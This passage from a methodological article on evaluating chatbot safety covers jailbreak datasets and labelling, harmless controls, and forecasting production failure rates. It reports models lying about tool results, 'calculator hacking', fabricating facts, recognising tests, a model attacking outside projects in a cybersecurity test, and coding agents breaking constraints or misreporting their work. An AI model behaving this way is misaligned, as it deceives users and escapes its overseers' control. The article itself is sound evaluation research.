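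Labellers can also agree and still produce labels that don't suit a new use. Shen and colleagues had three people decide whether each of 400 JailbreakHub prompts was a jailbreak or a regular prompt, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.925. Piet's team later checked whether the prompts were universal jailbreaks that could carry any payload, and rejected most of them.

Kappa can hide systematic errors too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain the word "you", but 51% of those that used "you" or similar words four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. On a smaller sample, Haiku, when used in one particular way, agreed with the human raters better than the open model Gemma did (κ of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels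 showed toxicity rising deeper into a discussion, whereas the human raters' labels and Gemma's showed it falling. Yue did not find the bias towards "you" in chatbot conversations, so it may not affect the operator, but other systematic errors could.

Agreement between two AI graders is even weaker evidence, because they may share mistakes. On 150 items from existing safety tests, Hu found a kappa of 0.92 between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' kappas with the tests' own labels were 0.89 and 0.87. These differences are small for so few items.

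The operator should publish the number of labellers, the share of items each labeller marked positive, raw agreement and kappa, broken down by label and language. It should also report the grader's false positives and false negatives against human labels on a random sample. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues introduce a measure only after comparing the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and they keep checking random samples afterwards.

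### Sampling what the screen rejected

In *sharetrawl*, the larger model scored 2,000 of the 151,783 conversations that the small model had rejected, and it flagged one. From this, *sharetrawl* estimates that the screen missed about 76 conversations in all, and at most 429. That is a small loss compared with the 14,998 flagged conversations, though the check would not reveal harm that both models miss.

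The operator would learn much less from a sample of 2,000. Its screen rejects about 989,000 conversations, which contain 50 of the 1,000 jailbreaks, or one in 20,000. There is about a 90% chance that the sample would contain none, and the screen could still have missed almost 1,500 jailbreaks (at 95% confidence), more than it found. The *sharetrawl* check worked well because harmful conversations were much more common there.

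The operator can improve its estimate by sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to be missed jailbreaks. Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to decide how often to draw each item, give every item some chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 40 of the operator's 50 missed jailbreaks are among the 20,000 rejected conversations with the highest scores. If the operator checks 2,000 of these, it should find about four jailbreaks, each representing ten. To show that the other 969,000 conversations contain fewer than 100 jailbreaks, it would have to check about 29,000 and find none. The stronger grader can screen those 29,000, leaving people to read roughly 290 false alarms.

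The stronger grader's rejections also need checking, which takes little work. It rejects about 9,900 conversations, including 47 of the 950 jailbreaks that reached it. If people read 1,000 of the rejected conversations, they should find about five jailbreaks.

In a curated set, the variety of missed jailbreaks matters more than their number. Losing 50 copies of familiar attacks does no harm, but a screen that misses every attack in Portuguese leaves a gap in the test. When a check finds a missed jailbreak, the operator should search the rejected conversations for similar ones before adjusting the threshold.

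### What the public labelled sets contain

Several public sets could supplement the operator's own prompts, but their names can give a misleading impression of how much real users wrote.

| Set | Written by real users | Added by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, by Lin and colleagues | 10,166 first messages, 1.75% of them jailbreaks | Labels only |
| WildGuard, by Rao and colleagues | 1,888 of 86,759 training items | Most other training items and all the test prompts |
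| WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* | The tactics, extracted from real messages | All 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies |
| JailbreaksOverTime, by Piet and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 distinct jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages | Most of the payloads |

JailbreaksOverTime lists 3,900 jailbreaks, but 3,000 of them come from repeatedly sampling 76 prompts from the JailbreakChat website, in proportion to their votes and how quickly those votes were growing. This repetition suits research on how attacks spread, but a set that tests resistance needs each prompt only once.

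The largest successor is JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) assembled from the datasets of earlier studies. It has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. The sources include both research attack methods and collections of user prompts. Pooling datasets carries over their labelling problems, but the operator can use JailbreakDB's source field to select the user-written prompts and relabel them.

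None of these datasets can replace the operator's own search. ToxicChat has the most natural mix of messages, but they all date from two weeks in spring 2023. Developers may also have trained their models on any of these datasets. The operator may find the datasets' category lists and labelling rules more useful than their prompts.

### Adding harmless controls

A model that refused every message would get a perfect score on the operator's 1,000 attacks. Hu shows that models with similar scores on harmful items can differ widely on harmless ones, which a test with only harmful items can't reveal. When asked to flag harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7% of it and Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5%, but Llama also flagged 85% of the harmless items, while Gemma flagged 27%. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite fault, flagging only 10% of harmless items but missing 54% of harmful ones.

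Chat models show the same trade-off. *WildTeaming at Scale* trained one version of a model on harmful examples alone and another on those examples plus harmless look-alikes, then tested both versions on 2,000 attacks and 250 harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

| Training examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful and harmless | 1.7% | 1.6% |

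Judged only on attacks, the first version seems safer. In use, it would refuse more than half of the harmless prompts of this kind.

The operator should pair each attack with a harmless control that matches it in subject, length, language and style. For a request to threaten a landlord with violence, the control could ask for a stern letter warning that the tenant will go to court. Controls can also use alarming words innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process?" from Rao and colleagues. Screening has already given the operator thousands of candidates, in the harmless messages that a classifier mistook for attacks. People should check these too, because Dobi and colleagues found that their labelling model's false positives were usually borderline rather than plainly innocent.

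Graders need to label refusal separately from harm. If a model declines to explain how to stop a Python program, its reply is harmless but still a mistake. The operator should publish both the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless control prompts the model refused. A combined score is less useful because it treats both errors as equally serious, though the operator may care far more about an answer that helps someone commit a crime than about a refused coding question.

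Controls that put a harmless question inside a jailbreak's wording are harder to score. *WildTeaming* counts refusing such prompts as an error, but an operator might reasonably prefer its model to refuse any attempt to switch off its rules, whatever question follows. The operator should decide which rule it wants before testing and score these controls as a separate group, since a model that follows the stricter rule would otherwise look needlessly unhelpful.

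## Estimating how often a model will misbehave after release

The operator uses its random sample to forecast how often its new model will fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues developed deployment simulation for this purpose and compared its forecasts with the traffic after each release. Many forecasts were close, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that failure rates would stay the same.

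### The procedure

1. **Sample prefixes.** The evaluator picks user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic and takes the prefix that ends with each one.
2. **Generate replies.** The new model answers each prefix once, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated review searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
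4. **Freeze the graders and estimate.** The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and counts failures. The share of failures is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the evaluator applies the same graders to the new model's real replies.

The first step samples user messages rather than conversations, so the resulting rates are failures per reply, and a chat with ten user messages is ten times as likely to be sampled as a chat with one. The landlord conversation has two user messages, so the evaluator might cut it after the request to rewrite the letter, which invites no harassment, or after the request to make the letter frightening.

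The graders have to stay fixed because an evaluator who adjusts them after seeing real traffic can make almost any forecast look accurate. The simulation stops after one reply, although a real user would often continue. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Scoring a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe most errors as ratios. For a forecast rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂, the symmetric multiplicative error is

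max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

Suppose the operator's simulation produces 60 harassment failures in 100,000 replies. The error is a factor of 1.5 whether the real rate is 90 or 40 per 100,000. A ratio suits rare failures because a rise from 1 to 31 is much more alarming than a rise from 60 to 90, though both add 30.

Ratios fail when a count is zero. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by estimating the rate from K failures in N replies as

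(K + 1/2) / (N + 1).

Adding 0.5 to each rate per 100,000 barely changes the harassment forecast, which becomes 60.5. But suppose the simulation produces no extremist replies and the operator later finds three among 100,000 real ones. The smoothed rates are 0.5 and 3.5 per 100,000, so the error, which is the ratio between them, is 7. If the operator had found only one, the error would have been 3. In rare categories, a couple of replies can determine whether a forecast looks accurate.

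A count of zero also doesn't rule out a real problem. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate, known as the rule of three. The operator's count of zero in 100,000 replies is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per 100,000, which would mean 1,500 extremist replies a month if the service sends 50 million replies a month.

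Comparing two models takes more data than estimating the failure rate of one. To distinguish a 1.5-fold rise in failures from chance, the operator needs about 40 failures from the old model and 60 from the new one, in samples of equal size. For harassment, 100,000 replies per model are enough. For a failure that occurs 4 times in 100,000 replies, the operator would need a million replies per model, and even then would detect a true 1.5-fold rise only about half the time.

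The check after release can understate a rise in failures, because the graders make the same kinds of mistakes before and after. With the operator's grader from the earlier example, 60 real failures in 100,000 produce a count of about 154. If the real number rises to 90, the count becomes about 181. The forecast then seems off by a factor of only 1.2, although real failures have risen by half. The operator should therefore have people check a sample of the grader's flags in both periods.

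### What OpenAI forecast and what happened

The study covered four releases of OpenAI's Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team analysed about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed content and nine concerned misalignment and evaluation awareness, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the conversations, and for the misalignment categories it also read the model's written reasoning.

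The team compared simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. The other used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's curated set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only nine of the content categories. Scores on these prompts are not rates, so for each category the team fitted a line, on a logarithmic scale, relating earlier models' scores to their real failure rates. Each line was fitted to only three models, which is very few.

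The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate after release | Simulation | GPT-5.2's real rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
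| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

Lying about tools became more than three times as common, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the old rate predicted the new rate much better than the simulation did. Across all releases, the median error was 1.5, and OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

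#### Against Challenging Prompts

Simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases, a content category's real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the prompts gave no direction. It is fair to count these ties against a curated set that has become too easy, but without extremism the result is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, which is thin evidence. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

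OpenAI made its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. The team registered a first version on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model was out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later found two errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts, and both corrections made simulation look worse. The p-value for simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts (the probability of a result at least this favourable if neither method were better) was 0.13 in the first version, 0.006 in the second and 0.047 after the corrections. The team does not treat the last figure as confirmatory. The first version's forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts.

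#### Against assuming no change

The team had also predicted that simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates, but it did not. The test scored forecasts by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is larger when the forecast gave the observed count a lower probability. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determine this difference. Simulation did worse on fabricated facts and better on lying about tools, and these two effects cancel out. Calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the net difference.

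OpenAI argues that the categories whose rates change most are the most important to forecast. Simulation predicted the real rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But selecting the categories that changed guarantees that the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and the operator does not know before a release which categories those will be.

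Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from stable differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasts from simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

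The operator would be sensible to publish the old rate beside each forecast. The simulation adds little when the two are close, but a difference gives the operator a reason to read the simulated replies before release.

### Old prefixes and an unfaithful test environment

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the habit of doing arithmetic in the browser tool while appearing to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Jayjader, a commenter on a Lemmy forum, quotes an OpenAI post that traces the habit to a bug in GPT-5.1's training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. According to the quoted post, the habit made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. It was also the method's best discovery, because an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 came out.

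A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different messages than users of the old one did, or because the test environment differs from the real product. After a release, the evaluator can separate these errors by also having the new model answer prefixes from its own traffic. The table applies this method to the operator, using invented rates per 100,000.

| Comparison | What differs | Operator's rates | Error |
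|---|---|---|---|
| New model on old prefixes, against new model on new prefixes | Prefixes | 60 and 75 | 1.25 |
| New model on new prefixes, against real traffic | Environment | 75 and 50 | 1.5 |
| New model on old prefixes, against real traffic | Both | 60 and 50 | 1.2 |

In this example the two errors partly cancel, so the forecast's accuracy overstates the quality of the simulation. The errors in a later forecast may not cancel.

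For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Old prefixes caused less error, and more recent ones might cause even less, since failure rates also vary within a single deployment. However, these were successive models in one product, so users had little reason to change what they asked.

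The operator can measure the environment error before release by having its current model answer old prefixes again and comparing the failure rate with that of the logged replies. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 answer prefixes from its own traffic, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so the operator should publish the comparison but not correct every forecast automatically.

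### Simulating the tools

The original environment is much harder to reproduce when the model uses tools. In a coding task, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or edit files, and those files will have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution was to have another language model imitate the tools' responses. The team tested this on the roughly 120,000 Codex sessions mentioned earlier, in which its own employees had used GPT-5.4, and forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The imitating model had four aids:

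- the record of the original session, so that the same call could get the same result;
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator can also use the original record to reproduce lost connections and other faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

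In the realism test, a judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated one half the time. This judge did so in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. GPT-5.4 served as both judge and simulator, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed. As more direct evidence, GPT-5.4's simulated misalignment rates roughly matched the real ones when it continued its own old sessions.

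In September 2026 OpenAI used the method for GPT-6 Astra. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Severe misbehaviour meant conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Allowing only for sampling error, the true reduction is between about 30% and 70%. Because both models continued the same tasks in the same environment, this comparison is probably more reliable than either model's rate on its own. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

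### Does the model recognise the simulation?

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.38% for production conversations. It classified nearly every transcript from a traditional evaluation as a test.

Williams and colleagues also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. It explicitly mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of production cases, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of tests designed to reveal misconduct. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and 62% to 76% of the misconduct tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within 2.6 times the production rate.

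The simulated tasks matched the original sessions less well for Astra. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several different models had produced those sessions, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater tendency to mention tests. A fair comparison would need Astra's own real traffic. OpenAI also compared the two models only on tasks where neither had written anything suggesting awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This filter works only if the models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol.

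### Rare failures and new uses

An audit needs more than one example to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would always detect a new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. On the same assumption, the operator's 100,000 replies can rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 5,000. A behaviour that affects one reply in 10,000 could go undetected and still appear 5,000 times a month.

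The operator can look for rare failures with the same kind of weighted sampling that helped it find missed jailbreaks. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose conversations for this kind of evaluation. Suppose the new model would fail in five of the operator's million conversations, and four of these are among the 10,000 that a classifier ranks as riskiest. A random sample of 100,000 would probably contain none or one. If the operator instead tests all 10,000 risky conversations and 90,000 of the others, it should find the four. But targeted sampling is much less useful for showing that there are no more failures. If the operator finds none among the 90,000, then by the rule of three there could still be about 33 among the 990,000 conversations outside the risky group.

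A different method estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the difference. Each reply gets the weight

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model.

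Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in five. A sample of 500 replies from the real model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The same number from the unsafe version would contain about 100. If those 100 have an average weight of 1/2,000, the estimated rate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. The operator would still need its logs to estimate how often users send such prompts.

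Sampling more old traffic will not reveal failures that depend on something new. If the operator's next model can search the web and the current one cannot, none of the million conversations will contain a search. Short chats are also poor evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for hours, and OpenAI advises matching evaluations to real runs in both length and content.

Tests written for a particular danger can cover situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not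 tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. None of the 54,218 ordinary coding tasks was flagged at the highest level of severity.

### An audit of real conversations about self-harm

Once a product is in use, its developer can also grade its real replies instead of simulated ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and compared the results with four existing benchmarks. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A fifth received research funding from the company but declares no competing interests. The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit.

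Ash and the general-purpose models scored close to 100% on two of the benchmarks, which had become too easy to be informative. A third measured how directly a model answers questions about suicide, which the team accepts is not in itself a measure of safety. On the fourth, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time, while its six competitors did so 17% to 52% of the time.

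For the audit, the team randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research use. A model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800. Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of these and shown the user a banner with crisis resources. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those, leaving three failures, all involving self-injury. Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automatic labels. They found a risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

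The real conversations contained things an evaluator would be unlikely to invent. One user had given Ash a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed later messages in this code, but Ash recognised them and offered help.

The audit and the benchmarks cannot show whether real conversations are harder than invented ones, because the benchmarks tested the bare models, while the audit covered the whole product, including its classifier and banners. Nobody audited the competitors' real conversations either.

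The failure rate also depends heavily on the denominator.

| Failures | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | Known failures among all sampled conversations |
| 3 of 800 | 0.38% | Failures among flagged conversations, including false alarms |
| 3 of 80 | 3.8% | Failures by Ash when there was a confirmed risk and the classifier had missed it |
| 0 of 600 | At most 0.5% | Upper bound for all conversations |
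| 0 of 6 | At most 39% | Upper bound for conversations with a risk |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% and the 0.5%. Both are correct, but most conversations involve no risk and so cannot produce this kind of failure. The last row is more relevant to a person in danger, and six cases are far too few to be reassuring. To lower that bound to 5%, clinicians would have to find about 60 conversations that involve a risk, with no failures among them. At a rate of one such conversation in a hundred, they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations.

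## Evaluating models from outside with public conversations

University researchers and government institutes cannot sample the operator's logs, but they can run a similar simulation on WildChat to forecast how often a model will fail. OpenAI has the production records needed to check such forecasts, and its researchers have published two accounts of how well the forecasts match real failure rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise to establish a rate and are much less accurate for failures that involve tools.

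### Running the simulation without private logs

An outside researcher follows the same procedure as the operator but takes the prefixes from WildChat's 2024 release and sends them to the new model through its API.

OpenAI's researchers did this with about 100,000 conversations per model. They regenerated only the final reply of each conversation, whereas their production simulations sampled user messages from anywhere in a conversation. If WildChat contained the landlord conversation, their method would always cut it after the request for a frightening letter, not after the harmless first request. A researcher who wants a rate per reply should sample user messages instead.

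The researcher also has to decide how to handle repeated prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour with experiments, groups WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. A cap makes more sense here than it did for the operator, which had good reason to keep its own automated traffic because the new model will have to answer it. An outsider has no reason to expect WildChat's bots to turn up on the operator's service.

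An outsider may also be testing a different system from the one people use. Sheahan and Carroll generated their WildChat replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. A model accessed through an API may lack the chatbot's instructions, tools or filters, so an outsider's forecasts could be less accurate than OpenAI's.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues tested three models. Sheahan and Carroll added two more and used 19 categories of failure, so their figures are not interchangeable with those from Williams and colleagues. The table shows errors as ratios, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

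| Result | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Average error using WildChat | 2.44 | – |
| Average error using recent production data | 1.75 | – |
| Correlation between forecast and real rates | – | 0.65 |
| Range containing 95% of forecasts | – | Within 1.04 orders of magnitude |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within a category |
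| Average error on misalignment, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error on misalignment, reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

An error of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 11. In the running example, the estimate from WildChat was 140 harassment failures per 100,000, while the estimate from the operator's own logs was 60. They differ by a factor of 2.3, which is close to the paper's average error. An outside researcher would have only the WildChat estimate and, allowing for a factor of 11 either way, could conclude only that the real rate is probably between about 13 and 1,500 per 100,000.

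Comparing models avoids some of this uncertainty because every model answers the same prompts. But a researcher who used WildChat to pick the better of two OpenAI models would still be wrong more than a third of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

WildChat can reveal model failures that emerged after people wrote its messages. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in production, so an outsider could have noticed the problem, provided the test gave the model its browser tool.

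#### Hiding the model's reasoning

Outside evaluators generally cannot read a model's raw written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge the misalignment categories. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, average errors rose only modestly in both accounts. Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, though a test on so few categories could easily miss a real effect.

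The average also hides differences between categories. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. Some categories are defined by the model's reasoning, as when OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. A grader that sees only the reply may recognise that a statement is false but can't tell whether the model was lying or mistaken.

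### What short chats leave out

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their eight misalignment categories as most relevant to agents:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that raw errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other 13 categories.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. A ratio error cannot be below 1, so an average 37 times larger must be at least 37, yet the average over all eight misalignment categories was 3.6. Sheahan and Carroll do not explain the discrepancy. Unsmoothed ratios may be the cause, since they become very large when a count is close to zero. If a model lied about a tool in one of 100,000 WildChat replies and in 200 of 100,000 real ones, that category's error would be 200. A likelihood-based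 penalty was also significantly higher for these categories, so the evidence that WildChat does worse on them is stronger than the evidence that it does 37 times worse.

This is likely because WildChat contains few of the situations that provoke these failures. A model has few chances to misreport a tool's result when it has no reason to use one, and most WildChat conversations are too short for a model to forget an instruction or lose track of unfinished work. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat might be even worse at predicting a coding agent's behaviour.

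In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much these failures depend on earlier events. They used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for places where a developer objected to what an agent had done, and kept 16,118 episodes. The model had to read whole sessions, because an objection in the eighth turn might make sense only given an instruction in the third. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. These percentages are shares of the episodes, not failure rates, and they leave out failures that the developer never noticed or corrected without comment.

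Length can matter even when a conversation involves no tools. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Most histories had about 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of the increase may come from testing a different set of conversations.

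The team released only the short histories because it could not reliably de-identify the longer ones. Outsiders therefore have the least access to the conversations that would best reveal this kind of failure.

*DelusionEval* also gives a measured example of the bias from selecting a model's failures. The original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, were sycophantic 62.2% of the time. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same prefixes again, the figure was 35.5%. They expected the drop, because they had chosen conversations in which the original model behaved badly. An outsider who compares a new model with the original replies should also rerun the old model.

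### Ranking models from several developers

Anyone can use WildChat, so it allows comparisons that private logs do not. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. They had GPT-5.4 flag each reply that contained anything it judged misaligned, rather than apply OpenAI's categories, because developers differ on what content is acceptable. They then ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

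Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with results from Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025. Petri gives an auditor model a scenario, such as an opportunity to deceive a user. The auditor plays the user and makes up the surroundings, including any tool results, while the tested model responds over several turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. They took the Petri scores from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), an essay by an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

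This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are invented and test for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists largely of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Ordinary conversations may carry a broad safety signal that also predicts how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct.

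The WildChat ranking almost certainly depends on common faults. A model that produced harassment at the operator's rate of 60 per 100,000 would do so in about six of 10,000 replies, too few to tell 15 models apart. Petri's overall score is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that its scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because they depend on how many of the 181 scenarios could provoke each behaviour. It also reports a separate score for each behaviour, so researchers could check whether the WildChat ranking predicts deception, for instance, as well as it predicts the total.

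Much of the agreement could also come from release dates. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. Two tests that both gave newer models better scores would rank the models similarly even if they had nothing else in common. A stricter check would compare only models released within a few months of each other.

#### Who supplies the grader

GPT-5.4 graded models from its own developer, OpenAI, and from competitors. It was not shown which model had written each reply, but OpenAI's models share policies and may favour answers that follow them. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this problem and repeated the grading with o3. Only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking does not depend on one particular grader. However, o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same preferences.

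*Petri 2.0* used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for its own comparison. An outsider ranking models on WildChat should do the same and publish each judge's ranking separately, so readers can see whether a judge favours its own developer. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. That removes one conflict of interest, but whoever runs Petri still has to choose a judge model.

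#### Do ChatGPT users' messages predict other firms' models?

WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and both accounts compare the forecasts only with ChatGPT's production rates. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts failures as well for other developers' models. Another company's customers may ask for different things, and in longer conversations its model has to continue from replies that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote. The agreement with Petri doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because Petri doesn't measure failure rates in production either.

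Only a developer with its own traffic can repeat the validation. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to do so, but none appears to have published a comparable study as of December 2026.

With little effort, the operator could help outsiders estimate a new model's failure rate in production by publishing its current model's rates on both WildChat and production traffic. Suppose those rates are 140 and 60 harassment failures per 100,000. If an outsider later measures 210 on WildChat for the new model, applying the same ratio gives an estimate of about 90 in production. The ratio may differ for a new model, so the operator should publish new figures after each release.

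### Public records of agents at work

Newer public datasets record what coding agents do as well as what people ask of them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published its records. The sessions in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) come from pages on the code-hosting site GitHub that show agents' work on public projects.

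| Dataset | Size | Permission | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 conversations, 2 million tool calls | Developers opted in | About 69% Claude Code |
| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks, 28.5 million tool calls | No opt-in; the logs were already public | Nearly all GitHub's Copilot agent |

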